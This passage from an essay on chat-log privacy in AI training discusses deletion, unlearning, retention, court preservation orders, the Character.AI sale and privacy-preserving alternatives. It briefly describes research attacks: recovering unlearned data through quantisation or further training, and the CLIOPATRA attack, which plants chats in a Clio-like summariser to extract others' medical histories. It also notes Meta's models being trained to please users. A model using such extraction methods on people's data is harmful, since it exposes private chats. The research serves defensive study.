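The transcripts show how deletion can fail even when a company intends it. Copies of a chat can exist in the user's history, a backup, a reviewer's queue and a labelled training example. If the company deletes only the copy in the user's history, it can still train on the labelled example.

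### Deletion before and after training

Deletion before training works because a model can't learn from text it never processes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale by removing text related to biological weapons before pretraining. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for as many as 10,000 steps of further training. Models that had learned the material and then gone through safety training resisted for far fewer steps. Removing a whole topic isn't the same as removing one person's chat, but both depend on the model never having processed the text.

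After training, the influence of a chat is spread across the weights. At each step, the developer adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g(w_t, x_t)$$

Here w stands for the weights, x for the examples in the batch, g for the direction in which changing the weights increases the error, and η for the size of the adjustment. Suppose Ruth's chat was in the batch at step 500. Every later step started from weights that her chat had changed. Deleting the file removes her chat from the company's disks but leaves the weights unchanged. Subtracting the adjustment made at step 500 wouldn't produce the model that would have existed without her chat, because the later adjustments would have been different too.

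Anthropic warns users that deleting a chat doesn't remove it from finished models or from training runs already in progress. A company could in principle skip a deleted chat that a run hasn't reached yet, but it would have to check for deletion requests during the run.

The faster a company trains on user sessions, the less time users have to keep theirs out. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, a programmer who regrets a session the next morning may already be too late. The GDPR allows a company a month to answer an erasure request, and in that time such a cycle could run 144 times. The company could wait a week before using each session, but that would defeat the purpose of live training, which needs fresh data. Users of such a product therefore need to decide whether to allow training before the session starts.

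### Retraining, unlearning and filters

Retraining without the deleted chat is the most reliable way to remove its influence on a model. As with a model deletion order, the developer can restart from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the chat. Retraining for every request would be far too expensive, but a developer can collect requests and leave out all the deleted chats when it trains the next model. This works only if the next model doesn't start from the old model's weights or learn from its answers.

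Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result more cheaply by adjusting the finished model. A common approach trains the model to do worse on the material it should forget while keeping its performance on everything else:

$$\min_w \; L_{\text{keep}}(w) - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}(w)$$

L is the model's error on each set of texts, and λ sets how strongly the developer pushes the model to forget. The error on Ruth's chat could be high because the model has lost the information or because it has only learned not to produce it.

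Tests suggest that the second often happens. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's general ability. On average, the models still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding their weights to 4 bits, a form of quantisation used to run models on cheaper hardware, raised that to 83%. Unlearning had changed many weights so little that rounding cancelled the change. For example, if 0.52 and 0.49 are both stored as 0.5, moving a weight from one to the other has no effect after rounding.

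Further training can also bring back supposedly unlearned material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues took a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books and trained it on general encyclopaedia text about Harry Potter. It began to reproduce passages from the books word for word. Someone might similarly try to recover Ruth's chat from a model by training it on ordinary text about lithium and family carers.

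The best recent results come from building something close to a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) partly randomised the weights of a model after unlearning, then trained it to imitate the version before randomisation. The resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one trained without the unwanted data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing power to produce. This is an advance for removing a dangerous subject once, but it still takes far too much computing power to repeat for individual requests.

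These attacks require access to the weights, or at least the ability to train the model further, so unlearning protects Ruth better in a hosted chatbot than in an open model. The experiments removed books or whole subjects, and the results may differ for a single chat. The developer also needs the text in order to unlearn it, so a company that had promptly deleted Ruth's log would have to ask her for another copy.

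Output filters require even fewer resources. A filter checks each reply and blocks it if it contains certain information, but the information stays in the weights. To block statements about Ruth's brother, the company would need to keep a record of who he is, and the filter might also block statements about other people with the same name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

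### What regulators accept

The EDPB's opinion on AI models allows an authority to order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data concerned or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, so an authority is unlikely to require the deletion of a major chat model over one conversation. The opinion also recommends letting people report personal data that a model has memorised and using unlearning to deal with the reports, though it doesn't treat unlearning as proof that the data are gone.

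In guidance from 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, favours retraining the model where this is proportionate and accepts output filters where it isn't, if the company can show that they work. Under the Hamburg authority's view that a model stores no personal data, deleting the log and correcting the output would be enough.

The CNIL's position seems the most workable. It gives Ruth's brother some protection immediately, until the company can remove the chat properly in its next training run. A company that uses filters should also have to remove the data in this way, since otherwise it could keep someone's data in its models for as long as the filter worked.

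### How retention limits affect learning

A five-year retention window holds about 61 times as many days of logs as a 30-day window. How much this matters depends on how the developer trains. Live training uses data within hours, so it would work almost as well with a one-week limit.

A reward model needs a longer window if ratings are rare. Suppose again that a developer needs 100,000 positive reactions and gets one for every thousand messages. It has to collect 100 million messages before the first ones expire:

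| Retention limit | Messages a day the service needs |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | 33 million |
| 30 days | 3.3 million |
| 18 months | About 180,000 |
| 5 years | About 55,000 |

A service with a million messages a day would have only 30,000 reactions in its log at any time under a 30-day limit. A uniform limit therefore favours large companies. A small company could update its reward model every month and delete the chats, since the model's weights would retain what it had learned. But without the chats, the company couldn't later correct bad labels or start again with a better method.

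Old logs also become less useful, so a window 61 times as long isn't 61 times as valuable. The accuracy of Meta's reward model for AI characters fell from 72.5% to 55.8% in two months. Its advantage over guessing (50%) therefore fell from 22.5 points to 5.8, or roughly by half each month. If the value of a log fell at the same rate, each month's logs would be worth half as much as the next month's. The total value of a very long archive, in units of the newest month, would be

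$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

On this assumption, five years of logs are worth only twice as much for training as the last 30 days. The estimate comes from one reward model for entertainment characters, and corrections to medical facts should stay useful longer than data on conversational tastes. Even so, it casts doubt on keeping everyone's chats for five years. Anthropic says the longer period will better support model development and safety work, but that reason is too general to show why five years is necessary rather than one.

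Some research, such as studies of whether people came to regret a chatbot's advice, needs old records. Rare failures can also take time to accumulate. If a particular drug error occurs once in 10 million messages, a service with a million messages a day will record about three cases in 30 days and 183 in five years. Three cases may be enough to notice the error, but probably not enough to find out what triggers it.

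Short retention also removes evidence about the training. If Ruth suspects that the company trained on her chat despite her opt-out, checking requires comparing her settings with the list of chats in the training data. If the company has deleted both, nobody, including the company, can show whether it respected her choice.

The company could keep a list of each chat's identifier, the user's training setting at the time and the training run that used the chat. The list would still be personal data, but it wouldn't include what the user wrote, such as a mention of lithium. An auditor would still need a small sample of the chats to check whether a filter had removed health information.

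### The preservation order against OpenAI

Courts can make a company keep data that it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it reproduces their articles. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve and separately store output logs that it would otherwise delete, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. Days later, the court refused to narrow the order.

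Willison (2025) points out that the order applied even to private chats. If someone deleted a ChatGPT conversation that summer, it would have disappeared from their history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy for the lawsuit. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, whose chats it had never stored.

The publishers had a serious argument that people who use a chatbot to get around a newspaper's paywall may be especially likely to delete the conversation, so the remaining logs could understate how often this happens. But the order also covered millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. A random sample would have served much of the publishers' purpose. If one reply in 100,000 copied an article, 20 million logs would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. A sample would be less useful for proving that ChatGPT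 had copied one particular article.

OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the continuing duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from it as of September 26, 2025, with some exceptions:

- OpenAI must keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.
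- It must go on preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers listed, wherever the requests come from.
- The ordinary duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit still applies.

If Ruth had deleted her chat in June 2025, OpenAI would have to keep it if she lived in California, with no end date set by the order, but the agreement would have released OpenAI from that duty if she lived in the EU. The European exception also eased a conflict with the GDPR, whose exemption for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member state law. OpenAI could still have argued that it needed the logs to defend itself.

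OpenAI had to hand over logs as well as preserve them. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to give the publishers 20 million anonymised logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI hadn't explained how this would endanger users' privacy, given a protective order in the case. The district court upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. A protective order limits who may read the logs and what they may do with them, but it doesn't make a chat like Ruth's anonymous.

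In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, this time from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. She put off deciding whether to sanction OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The older logs matter because they record what ChatGPT produced without the filter. If OpenAI had deleted all of them on schedule, the publishers would have had much less evidence of that behavior.

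### The sale of Character.AI

Bankruptcy can also weaken a company's retention promises. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It put its platform up for sale along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data also included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given some users.

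American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal information that conflict with a company's privacy policy. A court can still approve such a sale, but normally only after an independent privacy ombudsman has had the chance to advise it. Character.AI's policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" because other parts suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the office asked for an ombudsman. The office also noted that a Character.AI chatbot described itself as a "safe, confidential space" when users asked about privacy. In November, Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's attorney general, in *Keeping Kids Safe*, that the court had appointed a monitor to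 review the sale.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it and offered $10 million. Its contract required a court order that would transfer the chats without further consent from anyone (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI made several promises in the contract about user consent and age checks, but they expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules after that.

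Forty-two attorneys general objected on November 23 to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), they objected because the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could sell the chats again. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

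*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs as the winner with a bid of over $32 million, and stated that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. Adults' chats would transfer, and the exclusion doesn't clearly cover chats they wrote as minors. It could also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

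Character.AI argues that this isn't a sale to a data broker, because the buyer will run the same service and people will keep their characters and chat histories. That is a fair point, since deleting everything would also hurt users who value those histories. But it only justifies transferring a chat so that its author can keep reading it, not letting the new owner use it however it likes. The court could make the buyer honour the old privacy policy and deletion requests, but under the November contract its order couldn't impose duties that the buyer hadn't agreed to. If it did, the buyer might be able to withdraw.

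The sale also includes Character.AI's models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should wait until it knows how the company built them, since they may derive from data the company had no right to collect. He concedes that the assets lose value while the court waits. Excluding children's accounts doesn't remove what the models learned from children's chats, and the court can't tell how much that is without records of the training data. Character.AI expects the sale to close around December 31. An adult who deletes her chats before it closes may keep the text from the buyer, but the models will transfer unchanged.

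## Learning from use with less personal data

A company that never collects chats can't sell them in bankruptcy or be ordered by a court to preserve them. Developers can also learn about real use from donated conversations, paid panels, statistics about chats, and training methods that limit what a model or server can reveal about any one person. Each of these methods loses some of the information in ordinary logs.

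### Donated conversations

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes about a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from some 205,000 IP addresses. Users got free access to a chatbot running on OpenAI's models, but only after consenting twice. The first screen covered the collection, use, sharing and retention of their data. A pop-up then asked them to confirm that the data "may be published or shared".

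*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million conversations, gathered over five months on a free website where people could try 25 models. The researchers relied on terms of use that every visitor had to accept. Visitors could easily accept them without noticing that they allowed publication, whereas WildChat's pop-up presented that fact, the most surprising one, on its own.

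WildChat's users agreed to the exchange with two clicks, but their choice wasn't entirely free, because anyone with no other access to GPT-4 had a strong reason to agree. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users may have had low incomes, lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, or wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content.

These users also wanted different things from a chatbot. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the study period, 49% of the Copilot tasks were simple factual lookups and 12% were requests to generate text. In WildChat, the shares were 17% and 55%. A model trained on WildChat would therefore learn from relatively few questions like Ruth's about ibuprofen.

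Donated chats still contain a lot of personal information. WildChat's creators used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details before publication. For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined a sample of 5,000 WildChat conversations. A commercial detector still found personal data in more than 70% of queries, and GPT-4 found other sensitive topics, such as drug use or sexual preferences, in almost 15%. The 70% figure probably overstates the problem, because some of the names may belong to fictional characters. But the researchers also found a real passport number, and private emails that users had pasted in word for word. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that WildChat's creators later took steps to remove more personal information.

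Donation can improve consent, but publishing the donated chats exposes them to more people. If Ruth had donated her chat to WildChat, anyone could have downloaded her brother's diagnosis, and he would have had no say. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use the scrambled internet addresses in the dataset to link one user's conversations. A donor who changes her mind also cannot recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

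A company could avoid most of this by keeping donated chats to itself. It would ask for volunteers, perhaps in return for free access, and train only on their conversations. At a large service, a small share of users might provide enough data. If volunteers made 1% of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests, Cursor would collect about 330,000 requests every two hours. The volunteers might not be typical, but the company could compare how often they and other users accept suggestions, without storing the other users' code.

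### Paid panels and annotators

Paid participants know they are producing data, and a company can tell them not to write about real relatives. It can also ask them about things a log doesn't record, such as whether they still trust the model's advice a month later.

A panel of 1,000 people who each judge 50 replies a day can produce 100,000 judgements in two days. A service with a million messages a day would need 100 days to collect as many hearts. A small company might therefore do better with a panel than with its own logs, if it can afford the wages.

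Organisers can also choose members who match the wider population. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people, including samples that matched the British and American censuses, and recorded their ratings of models' replies in 8,011 conversations.

But paid participants may want different replies from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared PRISM with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers choose between two models' replies. Both groups favoured longer, more confident and more factually correct replies, but PRISM's participants preferred more polite and less casual language. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, similarly found that Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while annotators in PRISM and another dataset, HH-RLHF, disliked them.

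It is hard to tell how much of this comes from being paid. PRISM focused on controversial topics, where people may want a more careful tone, and Chatbot Arena's visitors aren't typical users either. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves open whether preferences collected in a professional setting transfer to ordinary users. Preferences also depend on the task. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected programmers' choices between suggestions while they worked in their own editors, and the resulting model rankings differed notably from those of existing benchmarks and preference leaderboards.

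Users' preferences aren't always the better target, though. Movva et al. found that Chatbot Arena's voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

Paid judgements can also be less informative than they look. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), outsiders judged transcripts on several separate qualities, but many of their scores reflected a single overall impression. An annotator who read Ruth's log might likewise score a draft well on every quality because it was fluent. A pharmacist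 could spot a dangerous dose but, unlike Ruth, couldn't tell that this dose wasn't her brother's.

### Summaries of what people ask

A developer can also study chats without training on them. Anthropic's Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, uses language models to turn conversations into statistics. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A model describes each conversation briefly and leaves out private details.
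2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model removes any summary that still contains private information.

Ruth's chat might be one of several thousand grouped under "questions about combining medicines". In a test on almost 20,000 artificial chats, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final summaries.

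Anthropic can use such summaries to decide what training data to create. Willison quotes an explanation that the company used Clio's topics to make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. It hired people to write examples on those topics and generated others artificially, instead of training on the conversations. A company that saw many questions about lithium could similarly pay pharmacists to write good answers, but it would not learn from the summaries that its model had got a particular dose wrong.

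Clio relies on practical safeguards rather than a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues explain is difficult to apply to its detailed written summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system by planting chats designed to expose other people's chats. An attacker who knew a person's age, sex and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats targeted.

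Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its real system. According to the project's *Appendix* (2026), when Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations this way, it drew random samples of about 250,000 for each group and revealed the dates only afterwards. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't cover an attacker who plants chats. Random sampling still protects any one person well. If the service had handled 250 million conversations in that period, Ruth's chat would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in a given sample, but she would lose that protection if the company analysed every chat.

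The privacy promises also depend on what Anthropic uses Clio for. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that results from safety runs can be linked to individual accounts.

Summaries are hard to check because the researchers can't read the conversations behind them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations themselves. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations, which are less casual.

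### Testing models on real chats

Some tests need the full text of conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having a new model write a new one. Software then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations, after removing account identifiers and identifying details.

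The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. For a problem that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean an estimate of 15 or about 7. The method can't be expected to measure problems that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it could miss a rare but dangerous drug error.

Donated chats can partly replace private ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same kind of test on 100,000 WildChat conversations. Their estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, even though the chats were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with agentic work than for other failures.

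OpenAI also uses people's reactions to find problems. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations. OpenAI doesn't train the model to improve users' mood, so it avoids the incentive to please people that made Meta's models say goodbye too often.

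### Does testing need the same permission as training?

OpenAI ran its tests only on chats from users who allow their data to improve its models, so Ruth's opt-out would have excluded her chat. Anthropic mentions a similar condition for the coding sessions it analysed for outside researchers, but not for the ordinary Claude chats.

There is a good argument for requiring less permission for testing than for training. A test doesn't store Ruth's chat in the model's weights, and the company can delete the chat afterwards. If the company uses the results to choose one of 16 candidate models, the choice can carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about all the chats together, too little to record even her brother's name.

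However, the company still has to copy her messages and process them for its own purposes. Under the GDPR it needs a legal basis for this, and the restrictions on health data make no general exception for tests. A test set can also become a training set if developers correct the replies that failed and train on the corrections, because they are then training on the users' prompts.

Leaving out everyone who refuses can also skew the tests. If people with serious illnesses opt out more often, the tests will understate medical errors. A company could fill this gap with donated chats or invented cases before resorting to the chats of people who refused.

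Clear notice and an easy way to refuse seem sufficient for testing on ordinary chats, provided the company keeps those chats out of training. Training needs stronger permission because its effects are harder to undo. A switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" should control both testing and training, since a user who turns it off could reasonably think she has refused both.

### Differential privacy

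Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of a calculation, such as a trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in whether they include Ruth's chat. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the chat can multiply the probability of a result. With ε = 1 the limit is e, or about 2.7, so a result with a probability of one in a million without Ruth's chat could have at most 2.7 in a million with it. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. It has to be much less than one divided by the number of records, because a method that simply published one random chat out of a million would satisfy the definition with δ equal to one in a million. If δ is zero, the guarantee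 is called pure differential privacy.

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing the training step. They calculate how each example would adjust the weights, shrink any adjustment above a fixed size, sum all the adjustments and add random noise. The noise hides the contribution of any one example but has less effect when the developer averages over many. Large companies can therefore get the same protection with less loss of accuracy.

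The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Suppose a company promises ε = 1 for each conversation, and Ruth has had 50 conversations, all of which mention her brother. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of datasets, from D₅₀ with all 50 to D₀ with none. Under pure differential privacy, each step can change a probability by a factor of at most e:

$$\Pr[M(D_{50}) \in S] \le e\,\Pr[M(D_{49}) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{50}\,\Pr[M(D_0) \in S]$$

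The guarantee for Ruth as a person is therefore only ε = 50. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, this limit would allow a result with a one-in-a-million chance to become certain. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

To promise ε = 1 for Ruth, the company could use ε = 0.02 for each of her 50 conversations, which requires much more noise. It could also train on only one conversation per user, or treat everything from one account as a single record and limit its total influence. The last two options also stop heavy users from dominating the training. None of these options fully protects the brother if his mother writes about him from her own account.

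Frequent updates also weaken the guarantee. If a company updates its model every two hours and each update uses Ruth's data with ε = 0.1, the simple upper limit on the total ε grows to 1.2 in a day and 36 in a month. More careful accounting gives lower totals when δ is above zero, but a company that trains live can't keep using the same person's data indefinitely under a fixed limit.

Differential privacy can make a model much less accurate. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained from scratch with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in 10 billion. It scored about 11% on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy. The scores were closer on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, at about 68% for VaultGemma and 74% for Gemma 3 1B.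 The two models also differ in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to everything one person wrote.

Developers normally use chat logs after pretraining, when differential privacy reduces a model's performance less. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2022), Yu, Naik and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 87.8% of the time with ε = 6.7 and 90.2% without differential privacy. But that ε lets a single training example change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 800, and the task is much simpler than chatting.

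Another approach is to train a model privately on real requests and have it write artificial ones. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes giving the artificial requests to annotators and to the chat model, so that annotators don't have to read the real ones. The artificial requests preserve the general mix of what people ask, but not how people reacted to the answers.

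Differential privacy also prevents a model from learning much from something only one user reports. A model can still learn to distinguish two lithium products if thousands of people complain that it confuses them, but if only Ruth notices, the noise is meant to hide her correction. The company still holds the original logs, so a hacker or a court could obtain them even if the model reveals nothing.

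### Training on the device and chats the company can't read

Federated learning leaves the text on the user's device. Each device trains a copy of the model on local data and sends back only the changes to the weights, and the company averages the changes from many devices. Google has trained word-prediction models for its Gboard keyboard this way. These weight changes can reveal what someone typed, so on-device training needs further protection, such as differential privacy or encryption that lets the company see only the combined total.

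Large chat models don't fit on phones. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a full set of changes to its parameters would be just as big. A phone could train a small add-on or a small reward model instead. But if the chatbot runs on the company's servers, Ruth has already sent her text there to get an answer, so training on her phone protects her only if the company deletes that text.

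Private inference addresses that problem by preventing the company from reading the chat even while its servers answer it. Apple handles what it can on the device and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute. According to Axios, Apple says this system uses the data only to fulfil the request and doesn't give Apple access to the content. Meta's Incognito Chat works similarly.

A company that can't read the chat can't train on Ruth's correction, summarise her question, replay it to test a new model or have staff review a dangerous conversation. It could still collect simple counts. Suppose each phone reports whether its user was satisfied, but randomly gives the opposite answer a quarter of the time. No single report is reliable, and each has an epsilon of ln 3, or about 1.1. With 100,000 reports, the company could still estimate the share of satisfied users to within about 0.6 percentage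 points, compared with 0.3 without the noise. It could use these counts to run an A/B test, but it wouldn't learn why people were dissatisfied.

Ruth could also choose to donate a single conversation. The feedback exception would work this way if, after a thumbs down, the app showed her exactly what it would share and let her remove her brother's diagnosis before sending it.

### How the alternatives fit online training

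Live training like Cursor's is the hardest use to replace, because it needs both users' text and fresh responses.

| Approach | Does it provide text to train on? | Can it provide fresh data within hours? | Can it capture rare reactions? | Who remains exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated conversations | Yes | Yes with active volunteers, no with an old dataset | Yes, if enough people volunteer | Donors and people they mention, especially if the chats are published |
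| Paid panels | Yes, but often from assigned tasks | Yes, if the panel works continuously | Yes for ratings, but not for problems only real users notice | Mainly the participants |
| Summaries and tests | No, unless the company creates new examples | Yes, but only to measure the model | Only if the problem is common enough | Users whose chats the company still stores and analyses |
| Differential privacy | Yes, with noise added during training | Yes, but each update weakens the guarantee | Poorly, if only a few people react | Users whose original logs the company keeps |
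| On-device training | Yes, but the text stays on the device | Only as fast as devices send updates | Yes, if many devices take part and noise doesn't hide the reaction | Users whose updates reveal what they typed |
| Private inference | No, unless the user shares a chat | Counts only | Counts can show how often, but not why | Very few, if the system works as promised |
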